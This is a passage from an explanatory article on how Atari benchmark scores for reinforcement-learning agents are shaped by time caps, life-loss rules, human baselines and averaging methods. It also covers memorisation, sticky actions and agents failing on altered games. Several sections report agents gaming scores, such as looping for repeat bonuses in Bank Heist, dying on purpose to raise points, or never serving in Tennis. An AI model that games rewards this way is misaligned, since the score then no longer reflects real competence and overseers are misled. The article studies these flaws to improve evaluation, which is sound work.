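| Seaquest | 12,282 | 20,670 | 20,670 |
| Bank Heist | 1,563 | 1,563 | 1,563 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 20 |

In Pong and Bank Heist, the game ended within five minutes, so the cap made no difference. In Atlantis, raising the cap from five to 30 minutes multiplied the agent's score by 6.6. Without a cap, the agent was still playing and scoring after 100 hours, when the researchers stopped it. In Enduro, the score also rose roughly in proportion to playing time up to 30 minutes, but without a cap the agent eventually lost, with 6,044 points. At its half-hour scoring rate, reaching that score would take about 78 minutes.

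When every agent survives to the time limit, the score measures how many points an agent earns per minute, not how long it could have lasted. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that three strong agents of the period had almost identical published scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball for this reason. As agents improve, they survive to the time limit in more games.

The cap can change which agent is ahead. The same researchers trained a second agent, Rainbow-IQN, which changes how Rainbow estimates the range of possible returns. In Atlantis, it led Rainbow by 130,475 to 129,392 with a five-minute cap and trailed by 839,433 to 858,765 with a 30-minute cap. In Defender, it led by about 500 points at five minutes and trailed by about 6,000 at 30. Without a cap, both agents played both games endlessly, so they tied. Each result comes from a single training run, so the gaps may be due to chance,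 but they would have counted as real in a published ranking.

Comparing scores from different time caps is an easy mistake. One paper reported 2,311,815 points in Atlantis for Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used learning algorithm. Toromanoff and colleagues think this is almost certainly wrong, because it seems impossible to earn that many points in 30 minutes, and Rainbow would have needed about 81 minutes. They add that another well-known paper made the same mistake and later published a correction.

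They conclude that episodes should have no cap at all, because people set their records over several hours and no agent can match those scores in 30 minutes. This argument is good for Atlantis, where surviving longer is better play, but weaker for a game with a score loop. In the invented game from earlier, the loop earns 100 points every two seconds, while finishing earns 4,000 points and ends the game.

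| Time allowed | Loop throughout | Finish at once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 15,000 | 4,000 |
| 30 minutes | 90,000 | 4,000 |
| 100 hours | 18,000,000 | 4,000 |

A short cap at least limits how far the looping agent gets ahead.

### A limit on idle time

Without a cap on episode length, another rule has to end episodes in which nothing happens. In SABER, their standard set of rules for training and testing Atari agents, Toromanoff and colleagues limit how long an agent can go without a reward.

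| Setting | SABER's rule |
|---|---|
| Length of an episode | No cap (in practice, 100 hours) |
| Time without a reward | 5 minutes at most |
| Lives | The agent gets no signal when it loses one |
| Actions | All 18, in every game |
| Randomness | The emulator repeats the previous action 25% of the time |
| Reported score | Average of 100 consecutive training episodes, after 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames |

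The idle limit stops an episode if the game freezes or the agent doesn't serve in Tennis, but lets a good player continue. It could cut off a player who needs more than five minutes to reach the next reward, although that is probably rare.

The idle limit doesn't stop a score loop, because each payment restarts the clock. Only the 100-hour limit would.

Toromanoff and colleagues report that in Bank Heist, Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham, the agent quickly found a loop that gave small rewards and spent its whole training repeating it. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, so the agent collected the same one over and over "until game timeout".

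Their own scores suggest that most of these loops were not endless. In Bank Heist, Kangaroo and Krull, Rainbow's average score is identical at all three time limits, and in Tutankham it differs by a quarter of a point. So the episodes ended within five minutes or very soon after, perhaps because the "timeout" was the game's clock or because the agent ran out of lives. Elevator Action looks more like a long loop. Rainbow's score rose slightly more than sixfold, from 13,421 at five minutes to 85,499 at 30. But it was still 85,499 with no time limit, so every episode had ended by 30 minutes.

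Comparing time limits is therefore an easy way to check for endless loops without watching the agent play. There is no endless loop if the score stops growing as the limit increases, but if it keeps growing, the agent may be looping or, as in Atlantis, may just be good at staying alive.

### Losing a life or losing the game

In many games the player has several lives, and the experimenter has to decide whether an episode ends with the first lost life or the last. In their 2015 work on DQN, Mnih and colleagues ended training episodes at each lost life but let test episodes run until the game was over.

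If training episodes end at each death, the agent learns that dying loses it all future points. When play continues instead, the agent loses only what that life was worth, which may be very little. The deliberate deaths in Road Runner and Q\*bert raised the score only because play went on afterwards, so ending training episodes at each death should make such loops much less attractive.

Machado and colleagues recommend ending an episode only when the game is over, not when the agent loses a life. They accept that agents find it hard to learn what a life is worth without a signal that one has been lost, but note that earlier work had found this signal could also make an agent play worse. Toromanoff and colleagues consider the signal unfair because it gives an agent information that its competitors lack.

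Toromanoff and colleagues' recommendation has a practical drawback. In Breakout and many other games, the player has to press a particular button to continue after losing a life. An agent that hasn't learned to do this can stay stuck on a motionless screen for a long time, filling its memory of past experience with useless frames. They suspect that having all 18 actions available makes the right button harder to find, but they think a general agent should be able to learn to press it.

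Researchers haven't agreed on whether losing a life should end an episode. According to Castro, the option to end episodes when a life is lost is off by default in Dopamine and Gymnasium, two popular software libraries, and on by default in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3. In his tests, this option had a large effect on DQN's reported performance. Two laboratories using different libraries can therefore run the same algorithm on the same game with default settings and publish different scores.

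### Which episodes count

An agent plays thousands of episodes during training, and its scores can vary a lot from one stage to another. The 2015 DQN paper reported the score of the best version of the agent, chosen from tests run at regular intervals. Many later papers did the same.

Picking the best version favours lucky measurements. Suppose an agent's true average stays at 1,000 points throughout training, but test scores vary randomly around it with a standard deviation of 100. The highest of 50 such scores will be about 1,225 on average, so the agent appears 22% better than it is. Machado and colleagues note that testing the chosen version a second time removes this bias, but the new score still doesn't show whether the agent kept its skill afterwards.

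In Centipede, an agent that used a fixed description of the screen instead of a neural network reached a high score early, and then its performance collapsed. DQN was steadier, but its best score was much lower. The first agent therefore looks far superior when agents are compared by their best version or by the area under the learning curve, which adds up performance over the whole of training.

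*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* recommends reporting the average score over the last 100 training episodes, ideally at several points in training, instead of the score of the best version of the agent. An agent then has to be playing well when it is measured to get a good result. DQN had its highest score at the end of training in only 35 of the paper's 60 games. In Asterix, for instance, it averaged 3,423 points after 100 million frames and 2,867 after 200 million. With five runs per game, none of DQN's declines over that period was statistically significant, so many of them may be due to chance. But in the other 25 games, reporting the best version would still have given a higher score than reporting the final one.

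Scores from training also reflect the random moves that the agent makes to explore, which were 1% of all moves in Machado and colleagues' tests of DQN. These random moves lower the score most in games where a single wrong move is fatal.

The rule about 100 episodes works badly without a frame cap. A 100-hour episode takes 21.6 million frames, so an agent that survives that long each time can complete only nine episodes in 200 million frames of training. Even under a 30-minute cap, 100 full-length episodes cover 10.8 million frames, during which the agent may have changed considerably. Under a five-minute cap, they cover 1.8 million.

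### Scores as a percentage of a human's

Researchers usually rescale scores before averaging them across games. If $a$ is the agent's score, $r$ the score of random play and $h$ the score of a chosen human, the *human-normalised score* is

$$s = 100\% \times \frac{a - r}{h - r}.$$

According to Castro, most researchers now report this figure, averaged over several games and training runs. The human used for comparison is usually the games tester Mnih and colleagues employed.

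The frame cap also affects the formula's comparison with people. The usual human baseline for Enduro is 860.5 points, and random play scores almost nothing. Rainbow's scores from the table above are therefore 43% of the human level at five minutes, 271% at 30 minutes and 702% without a cap. The human tester probably played longer than five minutes, since 860 points is more than twice what Rainbow or Rainbow-IQN earned in that time. If so, the 43% understates how well Rainbow plays compared with the tester.

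A single endless game can also dominate the mean. In Atlantis, the human scored 29,028 and random play 22,188, a difference of 6,840 points. Rainbow's 30-minute score was 836,577 points above random play, or 12,230% of that difference. An agent that matched Rainbow in Atlantis and played at random in the other 56 games of a 57-game benchmark would have a mean score of about 215% on this scale.

| Time allowed | Atlantis | Mean of 57 games | Median of 57 games |
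|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1,567% | 27% | 0% |
| 30 minutes | 12,230% | 215% | 0% |

With the longer cap, an agent that has learned one game appears more than twice as good as a human when its results are averaged across all the games. The median, the middle result when the games are ranked by score, correctly shows that the agent plays most of them very badly.

The scale also breaks down where the human did badly. In Tennis, the human baseline is −8.3 points and random play gets −23.9. An agent that never serves stays at zero, which is

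$$\frac{0 + 23.9}{-8.3 + 23.9} \approx 153\%$$

of the human level. In Double Dunk, where the human scored −16.4 and random play −18.1, a score of zero comes to more than 1,000%. Rainbow's average under SABER was exactly zero in both games. A table of percentages would list these as two superhuman results.

### World records as the human baseline

Toromanoff and colleagues suggest comparing agents with the best human players instead. They collected world records for 58 of the platform's games from Twin Galaxies, a video-game records site, and replaced $h$ in the formula with each game's record.

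The median record was about 4,400% of the usual human baseline, and the mean was about 99,300%. The original version of Rainbow had a median of about 200% and a mean of about 800% against the same baseline.

Video Pinball alone accounts for roughly 85% of the mean of 99,300%. In that game, the human beat random play by only 1,947 points, while the world record is over 89 million, so the record comes to about 4.6 million per cent.

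The median is better evidence. In a typical game, the record holder's margin over random play was about 44 times the tester's. An agent at 200% has comfortably beaten the tester but is still far below the best human play. "Superhuman" in the Atari literature has therefore usually meant better than one person who had practised briefly. That was a reasonable milestone in 2015, but it doesn't show that agents play better than people can.

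On the new scale, Rainbow looks much weaker.

| Time allowed | Median | Mean | Games above the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |
| No cap | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 |

Rainbow-IQN had a median score of 2.61% with a five-minute limit, the same as the older agent, Rainbow, had with a 30-minute limit. Giving Rainbow 25 more minutes therefore raised its median as much as improving the algorithm did at five minutes.

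These changes in the median depend on very few games. With 58 games, the median is the average of the 29th and 30th results. When the cap went from five to 30 minutes, Atlantis rose from 1.0% to 7.9% and moved from the lower half to the upper half, which accounts for nearly all of the median's increase. Removing the cap also moved Defender into the upper half, from 0.4% to a nominal 200%.

Toromanoff and colleagues chose 200% of the world record as a conventional score for endless games, which have no final score. Atlantis and Defender together account for about nine tenths of the mean's rise from 17.09% to 24.54%, and they are two of the three games above the record. If the researchers had instead extrapolated Rainbow's half-hour scoring rate in Atlantis to 100 hours, that game would have counted as about 1,600% and the mean would have doubled to 49%.

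Other rules made more difference than the cap. The original Rainbow's published scores had a median of 4.20% of the records. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained it under Machado and colleagues' rules and kept the 30-minute cap, the median fell to 2.61%. This drop of 1.59 points is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both followed the same rules. It isn't clear which rule was responsible, because the retrained agent had no information about lives, had to choose among all 18 actions and had its moves repeated at random. The original figures also came from the best version of the agent.

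World records are a demanding baseline and not an entirely fair one. A record is the best game anyone has reported, while the agent's score is an average over many games. The Q\*bert network that scored nearly a million in 8 of its 30 games would look much better if only its best game counted. Seven of the records are 999,999 or exactly a million, which suggests players stopped where the counter rolls over. An agent can also keep playing long after a person would have to sleep. If Rainbow kept scoring at the rate it does in half-hour games, it would pass the Atlantis record of 10.6 million in a little over six hours.

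A record score also doesn't show whether the player who set it finished the game. Kapturowski and colleagues report average scores for Agent57 and MEME in Krull that are well above the record of 104,100 points, but those averages may come from the game's endless loop.

### Beating the baseline in every game

Some researchers avoided averages by asking whether an agent beats the human baseline in every single game. An agent can't pass this test by earning an enormous score in Atlantis. Kapturowski and colleagues saw a need for this test because most of the leading agents did very well in most games, which gave them very high means and medians, but failed completely in a few, such as Pitfall and Montezuma's Revenge. Failing a handful of games doesn't change the median and barely changes the mean.

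Agent57 passed the test in 2020, after the equivalent of about 41 years of play, and MEME passed it in 2022 after 75 days. Agent57 needed 9 times as many frames as MEME to beat the human at Road Runner and 721 times as many at Skiing, and the median across games was 35 times as many.

These results showed that a single learning method could reach the usual human baseline across the whole benchmark, but they are weaker evidence of how well agents can play, because the baseline is so low in many games. MEME's average score in Kangaroo after a billion frames is about 580% of the human baseline but only 1.2% of the world record. The baseline is also measured only in points, so an agent could reach it in Tennis by never serving and in Kangaroo by punching monkeys on the bottom floor.

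A pass/fail measure can't show which of two agents is better once both have passed, so researchers have to compare training time, as Kapturowski and colleagues did, or go back to averages.

### The interquartile mean

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues proposed a more robust average called the *interquartile mean*. It pools the normalised scores from all games and training runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest.

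For example, suppose an agent's scores in eight games are 0%, 5%, 20%, 60%, 80%, 140%, 300% and 12,230%. The mean is 1,604%, almost entirely because of the last game. The interquartile mean uses only the middle four:

$$\frac{20 + 60 + 80 + 140}{4} = 75\%.$$

The median of these scores is 70%. It depends only on the two middle results, so it can jump when a single game crosses the middle, as Rainbow's did. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the results, which makes it less sensitive to chance. Researchers usually publish it with a confidence interval, which shows how much it might change if they repeated the training runs.

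The interquartile mean can't correct a score that was misleading before averaging. Suppose the agent learns to loop instead of finishing the level in the game where it scored 140%, and its score there rises to 280%. The interquartile mean rises from 75% to 110%, and the agent appears to have overtaken the human. A longer frame cap or a weaker human baseline would raise the figure in the same way.

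Discarding the lowest quarter also hides failures. The agent above could score 5% or 0% in its second-worst game without changing the result. In the Atari benchmark, the lowest scores often come from games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where points are rare and the player has a definite task to complete. A better score in these games would be the most convincing evidence of progress, but an agent can fail at all of them without lowering its interquartile mean.

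The reported score also depends on which games are included. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on several subsets of the benchmark, with five training runs per game, and found that the interquartile mean could rank them very differently depending on the subset. Researchers often test on a subset to save computing time, but their subsets differ. One proposed remedy is a fixed set of five or ten games, selected because results on them predict results on the full benchmark. This makes papers easier to compare, but it also reproduces any flaws in the full benchmark's score.

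### Reporting in 2025

By 2025, the standard software had default settings for some of these choices. The usual defaults Castro lists include four-frame steps, four-screen inputs, and up to 30 steps of doing nothing at the start of each episode. Most libraries also leave out the actions that a game ignores, although Machado and colleagues and SABER call for all 18 actions. Castro found that this choice can also have a large effect on DQN's scores.

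The length of training varies even more. Some papers still use 200 million frames, others use 100, 40 or 4 million, and a popular test of fast learning allows only 400,000, or just under two hours of play. Castro cites work in which the ranking of algorithms changed with the length of training. In the two-hour test, an agent that survives to a 30-minute cap in every episode completes fewer than four episodes, so its score can't be averaged over the last 100.

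Castro asks researchers to state all such settings and to choose a training length that suits their research question. He also wants them to return to tuning algorithms on one set of games and comparing them on another, a practice that has become less common since the first benchmark.

His most relevant advice here is to rely less on overall averages and to analyse results game by game. Rainbow's results support this. Its median score rose by a fifth when the five-minute cap was removed, and the table of individual games shows that two games were responsible. In both, the agent had simply been allowed to keep playing, but the median alone makes the change look like a modest general improvement.

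## High scores without general skill

An agent can pursue a game's intended goal, score well under fair rules and still lack the general competence that the benchmark's designers were looking for. A high score at Asterix is good evidence of that competence only if the agent responded to what was on the screen and could do so again if the game went a little differently.

### Memorising a game

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and neither did the original ALE. In almost every game, play began in the same state and the same actions always led to the same result. An agent could therefore score well by finding one good sequence of actions and repeating it, without looking at the screen. Such a fixed sequence is an *open-loop* policy, whereas a *closed-loop* policy chooses each action based on what the agent observes.

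Machado and colleagues tested how far memorising could go with the Brute, an algorithm that some of them had designed to exploit this weakness. It works as follows:

1. The Brute treats the entire history of an episode, meaning every action and screen since the start, as its current situation.
2. It stores these histories in a tree, with the reward that followed each action. Without randomness, a single try shows what an action does at that point.
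3. It works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the best continuation from each point.
4. It replays the best sequence found so far, with an occasional random action in case that leads to a better one.

The Brute treats identical screens as unrelated if different actions led to them, so nothing it learns in one part of a game helps in another. In 2015, under a different test procedure, it still outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

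Machado and colleagues compared it with DQN and with an agent that learns from a fixed, hand-designed description of the screen. Each agent trained for 50 million frames. The table gives average scores, first without randomness and then with *sticky actions*, a rule that sometimes makes the emulator repeat the agent's previous action.

| Game | Brute | Hand-designed description | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
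| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

Without randomness, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. Adding randomness through sticky actions cut the Brute's score by at least 60% in every game. In Space Invaders it fell to 148 points, no better than random play usually scores. DQN's largest loss was 11%, in Asterix, which is good evidence that it had learned more than a fixed sequence of actions.

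Evolved networks showed the same weakness in an earlier study by Hausknecht and Stone. Networks that memorised their moves did much worse once the researchers added mild randomness. Networks trained with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but handled disturbances better. Ranking the networks by their scores in the deterministic games would therefore have favoured the less robust ones.

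### How sticky actions work

Suppose the agent chooses action $a$ at time $t$, and the emulator last executed $A_{t-1}$. With stickiness $\varsigma$, the emulator executes

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma, \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma. \end{cases}$$

Machado and colleagues set $\varsigma$, the probability that the emulator repeats the old action instead of using the new one, to 0.25. The emulator makes this random choice on every frame, even if the agent chooses a new action only every fourth frame. The chance that the old action continues for exactly $k$ more frames is $\varsigma^k(1-\varsigma)$. (The paper prints this with $\varsigma$ and $1-\varsigma$ swapped.) The average delay is $\varsigma/(1-\varsigma)$, or a third of a frame. Only one new action in 256 has no effect during its four frames.

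A player who watches the screen can correct for such small delays, but one who repeats a memorised sequence cannot, so one late move can change everything that follows. If a sequence contains 100 changes of action, the chance that all of them take effect on time is $0.75^{100}$, or about one in three trillion.

Random starts are a gentler alternative because they don't interfere with the agent's actions once it begins playing. The agent either does nothing for a random number of steps at the beginning or starts from a position that a human player had reached. Both methods prevent it from replaying a single sequence from the usual start. But the game is still deterministic after that, so an algorithm like the Brute can memorise a sequence for each starting position, and a perfectly timed exploit such as the one in Q\*bert can still work. Doing nothing at the start also makes no difference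 in Freeway. Human starting positions vary more, but someone has to choose them, and they can change how many points are available. For example, an agent that enters a game of Pong halfway through may no longer be able to win 21 points.

Replacing some actions with random ones would also stop memorisation, but it would hurt competent agents more. In Q\*bert, a single wrong hop can send the player off the pyramid. A sticky action only repeats the agent's previous action, so a careful agent can stop pressing the joystick before it reaches the edge. With sticky actions, Machado and colleagues found that DQN and the hand-designed agent both scored lower than in earlier published results in only three of 60 games: Breakout, Gopher and Pong.

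### One action in Centipede

Sticky actions can't reveal every policy that ignores the screen. Kelly and Heywood reported 12,890 points in Centipede for a policy that always takes the same action. Repeating the previous action doesn't affect such a policy, because it would have taken that action anyway.

The policy's score is slightly above the usual human baseline for the game and more than twice that of the Double DQN agent trained on clipped rewards. These figures come from different experiments, so the small lead over the human tester means little. Still, a "human-level" score in Centipede doesn't require dodging, aiming or any reaction to the centipede. The policy shoots at what it is supposed to shoot at, so the problem is how little skill that score requires rather than the game's goal.

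The baselines in the first ALE benchmark included policies that repeat a single action throughout the game. Publishing the best score from these policies beside each agent's score would be an easy way to find other games where, as in Centipede, repeating one action can earn a high score.

### The other paddle in Pong

Delfosse and colleagues found that Pong agents could learn to position their paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's.

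The usual way of inspecting a network is to map the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's choice. In Pong, the map highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible, but it did not show how much the agent depended on seeing the opponent. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible, the agent failed even to catch the ball, although the ball was as visible as before and the opponent was still playing.

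In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested a different change, making the opponent stand still whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. The opponent's position therefore stopped being useful just when the agent needed it. DQN went from winning by 19 points to losing by 15. Four other agents also went from winning to losing heavily, while a sixth, IMPALA, still won, by 6 points instead of 9. IMPALA gathers experience from many copies of a game at once and uses a more complex network.

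A network may play badly on any unfamiliar screen, so these failures alone don't prove that the agents were following the paddle. Delfosse and colleagues' interpretable agents provide more direct evidence because people can read their decision trees. When the researchers removed the distance to the opponent from the agent's inputs, the agent had to use the ball, which corrected the fault.

Following the paddle is a good strategy in ordinary Pong, and the agents won their games. Their scores accurately measured how well they played against this one opponent, but it would be wrong to conclude that they had learned to return a ball.

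### Familiar games with one thing changed

Earlier studies had tested agents on harder versions of their games, but a drop in score could reflect the added difficulty. Blüml and colleagues therefore looked mainly for changes that make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same. The games' source code isn't public, so they changed values in the console's memory while the game was running. By 2025, their collection, an expanded version of HackAtari, contained more than 200 changes for 33 games.

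Researchers tested agents on 32 altered versions of 17 games. The agents had trained only on the ordinary versions, mostly for 200 million frames and with sticky actions. They could not learn during the test, which lasted 30 episodes for each version.

For comparison, the researchers recruited 160 people online and kept the results of the 128 who completed the study properly. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played an altered version for 15. They received a fixed payment and a bonus for high scores. The table shows some of the results. PPO stands for Proximal Policy Optimization.

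| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite | Ice blocks stand still in line | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Seaquest | No enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball are red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders | Shields are three pixels further right | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
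| Pong | Opponent waits while the ball approaches | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Bank Heist | Two police cars chase the player | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People did better after the changes in 13 of the 15 games they were tested on. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, so it is doubtful that those two changes are simplifications. IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15, and the other networks that learned from pixels did worse still. But in Star Gunner, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 when the flying enemies stood still.

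Some of these failures are more informative than others. Removing the enemies from Seaquest also removes the points for shooting them, so a score of zero shows that the agent had learned no other way to score. It may still be good at the game it trained on. In Breakout, by contrast, only the colours changed, so the agent's old strategy would have worked just as well if it had recognised the ball and paddle. PPO's fall from 391 to 4 is therefore strong evidence that its skill depended on the exact picture.

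### How fair the comparison with people is

To compare changes across games, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play, $R$, from each player's score, $S$:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(S_{\text{altered}} - R_{\text{altered}}) - (S_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|S_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}.$$

By this formula, PPO lost 85% in Pong, while people gained 55% by improving only three points, from −15 to −12. People had barely learned the game, so their scores had little room to fall and a small improvement produced a large percentage gain. Even after its drop, PPO was only about three points behind them. In Breakout, IMPALA lost 75% and still scored seven times as many points as the average person.

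The people also had an advantage. They always played the altered version last, after up to half an hour of practice, and unlike the agents, they could keep learning during the 15 scored minutes. A control group that played only the original game would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice. The number of players was also small, at least eight per game, and their results varied widely. In Frostbite, the 95% confidence interval for the altered game runs from 1,369 to 15,306 points.

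Practice could make people somewhat better at an altered game, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because PPO lost nearly all of its performance when two objects changed colour. The study's title makes a broader claim, but in a footnote Blüml and colleagues limit "intelligence" to the ability to adapt to simpler versions of such tasks. Their results support a large gap in that ability.

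A defender of the benchmark could reply that nobody trained these agents to handle red paddles. The ALE's designers wanted a learning algorithm that worked in many games, not a trained network that did. Blüml and colleagues draw this distinction and say that they are testing the networks. Their results are therefore evidence against the claim that a trained network with a high score understands Breakout, but not against DQN's learning procedure.

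### Newer tests in JAXtari

*JAXtari*, from October 2026, reports similar failures in newly written versions of 15 games. Its researchers trained PPO for 10 million steps on each game, then tested it on altered versions without further training. Performance fell in most cases, including after some changes that made the game simpler. In several games, an agent that learned from the screen failed when only the objects' appearance changed.

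The evidence is narrower than in the 2025 study, because the researchers tested only one learning algorithm and had no human players. They also left sticky actions off. Some of the available changes, such as a penalty for shooting in Asteroids, alter what the player should do, and the paper warns that not every change is a meaningful test of generalisation. It recommends separating changes to the picture, the game's behaviour and the rewards. This would help avoid treating Seaquest without enemies and Breakout in red as the same kind of test.

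The main advance is speed. PPO needed an average of 32 minutes to complete 100 million steps from pixels on one graphics processor. This makes it practical to train agents on many versions of a game, varying the colours and rules during training, and then test them on versions they haven't seen. Neither study has run this test, which would show whether more varied training fixes the problem.

### Training games and test games

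Researchers can also overfit an algorithm to the benchmark by tuning its settings, such as the learning rate. The first ALE paper guarded against this by tuning on five games and testing on others. Machado and colleagues found that later work followed this practice inconsistently, with some researchers tuning on the entire suite and others tuning separately for each game. A score obtained by tuning on Seaquest shows how well the algorithm can play Seaquest with expert help, but it is weaker evidence of how well the algorithm would play a new game.

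Keeping training and test games apart protects only against tuning within one project. Researchers have published results on the same 60 or so games for more than a decade, and are likely to build on ideas that did well there. The test games therefore influence the design of new algorithms even if nobody tunes settings on them. Machado and colleagues acknowledged that testing on entirely new problems would be ideal, but considered it impractical.

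The split tests whether an algorithm's settings work when it learns another game from scratch, whereas an altered game tests a network that has already been trained. An algorithm can pass the first test easily and still produce a network that fails in red Breakout.

Machado and colleagues ended their paper with five open problems on which the ALE had helped researchers make progress: learning useful descriptions of the screen, planning with a learned model, exploration, transfer between games, and learning from another policy's experience.

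### Learning to describe the screen

*Representation learning* means turning raw input, such as pixels, into a description that helps an agent act. A good score from pixels shows that a network has found a workable description. DQN found one without a designer specifying the features, but it needed a lot of data. After 10 million frames, it beat an agent with a hand-designed description in fewer than 20% of the games. By 100 million frames, the two agents performed about equally well.

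The score doesn't show how the network represents the game. The network might represent a ball as an object with a position, or as a patch of a particular colour that usually appears in certain places. Both can work equally well until the ball's colour changes.

One response is to give the agent the objects directly. Blüml and colleagues tested a PPO agent that received only the outlines of objects, without their colours. When the player in Boxing turned red, this agent stayed at 96 points, while ordinary PPO fell from 99 to −1. But when the cars in Freeway stopped, the agent given outlines fell from 33 to zero. The outlines helped when objects looked different but didn't ensure that the agent would respond sensibly when they behaved differently. Separate software found the objects, so the Boxing result doesn't show that the agent could learn to find them itself.

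### Planning with a learned model

The early search agents' high scores measured how well they planned with a perfect model of the game, the emulator itself. A person has no such model, and neither does a robot in most real tasks. Learning a model from experience and planning with it is a harder problem.

In 2017, Machado and colleagues knew of no clear success at planning with a learned model in the ALE. An early model of Freeway made small errors within 15 steps. When the chicken reached the other side of the road, the model failed to add the point or return the chicken to the start, and later the cars began to disappear. Small errors accumulate because each prediction builds on the last. A model with a 99% chance of getting each step right would have only a 37% chance of getting 100 steps in a row right. The best models of the time looked accurate for up to 100 steps but ran much more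 slowly than the emulator.

Some agents now learn a model of their environment and plan with it. Blüml and colleagues describe one, Dreamer, which trains inside a compact learned model and so needs less real experience. They didn't test it, so their results don't show whether a learned model helps an agent cope with an altered game.

A game score is a poor measure of an agent's model of the game. An agent can play well with a model that is wrong about everything except the few objects that matter, or play badly with an accurate model and a weak search. Researchers can test a model more directly by comparing its predictions with what happens next. *JAXtari* makes this easier because its programs keep each object's position in readable form.

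### Exploration

In games with rare rewards, low scores are unusually informative. An agent with zero points in Montezuma's Revenge hasn't found the first reward, and reaching it can take thousands of actions. Random exploration has little chance of finding it within 200 million frames, and visiting every possible state is infeasible because the console's 128 bytes of memory allow up to $2^{1024}$ states.

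Pitfall and Tennis are even harder because random moves are more likely to lose points than gain them, so an agent may learn to stand still. As of 2017, only agents that learned from demonstrations had succeeded in Pitfall.

Agents have probably improved more at exploration since then than at any of the other four problems. Agent57 and MEME passed the usual human baseline even in these three games. You can't tell from a high score how much help an agent had, though. Pohlen and colleagues' agent learned from an expert's recordings, and the main version of Go-Explore could return to any promising situation by loading a saved state. Both found rewards that earlier agents had missed, but an agent that has only its own experience and must play its way back each time faces a different problem.

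*JAXtari* reports that Montezuma's Revenge and Skiing are still difficult for standard algorithms. Machado and colleagues suggested that agents might need to explore as people do, by trying out arrangements of objects or new levels instead of individual joystick movements.

### Transfer between games

A person who has played Space Invaders already knows much of what Demon Attack requires, since both involve moving a ship along the bottom of the screen and shooting at enemies above. Most ALE agents start each game with a new network, so their scores don't measure *transfer*, the use of what an agent learned in one task to learn another faster.

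By 2017, researchers had tried transfer on at most about a dozen games, usually similar ones, and generally had to train an expert network for each game first. Experience with one task can make another harder to learn. A single network that plays all 57 games, such as the one trained with Pop-Art, might store 57 separate skills, so it isn't proof of transfer. To show transfer, researchers would have to compare how quickly a trained network and a new one learn an unfamiliar game.

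Machado and colleagues added a more manageable test to the ALE. Many Atari games had switches for choosing a *mode*, which could change the rules or add actions, and a *difficulty* level. Earlier versions of the ALE used only the default settings. The new version lets researchers choose any single-player combination, so an agent can train on one variant of Freeway and then play or continue learning on another. Since the variants look and work alike, earlier experience should be more likely to help.

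The games' makers designed these versions with no agent in mind, which is an advantage over HackAtari and JAXtari. But they often make the game harder, so a low score is difficult to interpret. In 2018, Farebrother and colleagues found that DQN did not carry its skill over to harder versions of its games without further training. The failures on simpler versions in 2025 suggest that added difficulty was not the whole explanation.

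### Learning from another policy's experience

An agent learns *off-policy* when it improves one policy using experience that another policy produced. DQN does this when it learns from games played by earlier versions of itself. Reliable off-policy learning would let agents reuse far more data, including games from very different players.

DQN's scores show that its own combination of techniques usually works. It learns from random samples of past experience, and it calculates its targets with a second, slowly updated copy of the network, which helps keep learning stable. Without such measures, the estimates in this kind of learning can grow without limit. The scores don't show why the combination works, and Machado and colleagues noted that existing theory couldn't fully account for the algorithms that achieved the best results in the ALE.

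An average score can also hide how unreliable training is. DQN's final average of 2,867 points in Asterix came from five training runs with a standard deviation of 1,355. The agent with the hand-designed description averaged 4,395 over 24 runs, with a standard deviation of 461. Its score was highest at the end of training in 50 of 60 games, compared with 35 for DQN. This agent learned *on-policy*, from the moves of the policy it was improving, while DQN learned off-policy. The comparison doesn't establish that off-policy learning caused the difference, because only DQN used a neural network.

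Later algorithms correct for the difference between the policy that collected the data and the one being trained. IMPALA uses such a correction. Blüml and colleagues suggest that this and its network design may have helped it cope better with altered games, but they didn't test the two separately. Researchers were still working on the stability problem in 2026, when *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* proposed further changes to deep Q-learning algorithms.

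## Measures of progress other than the score

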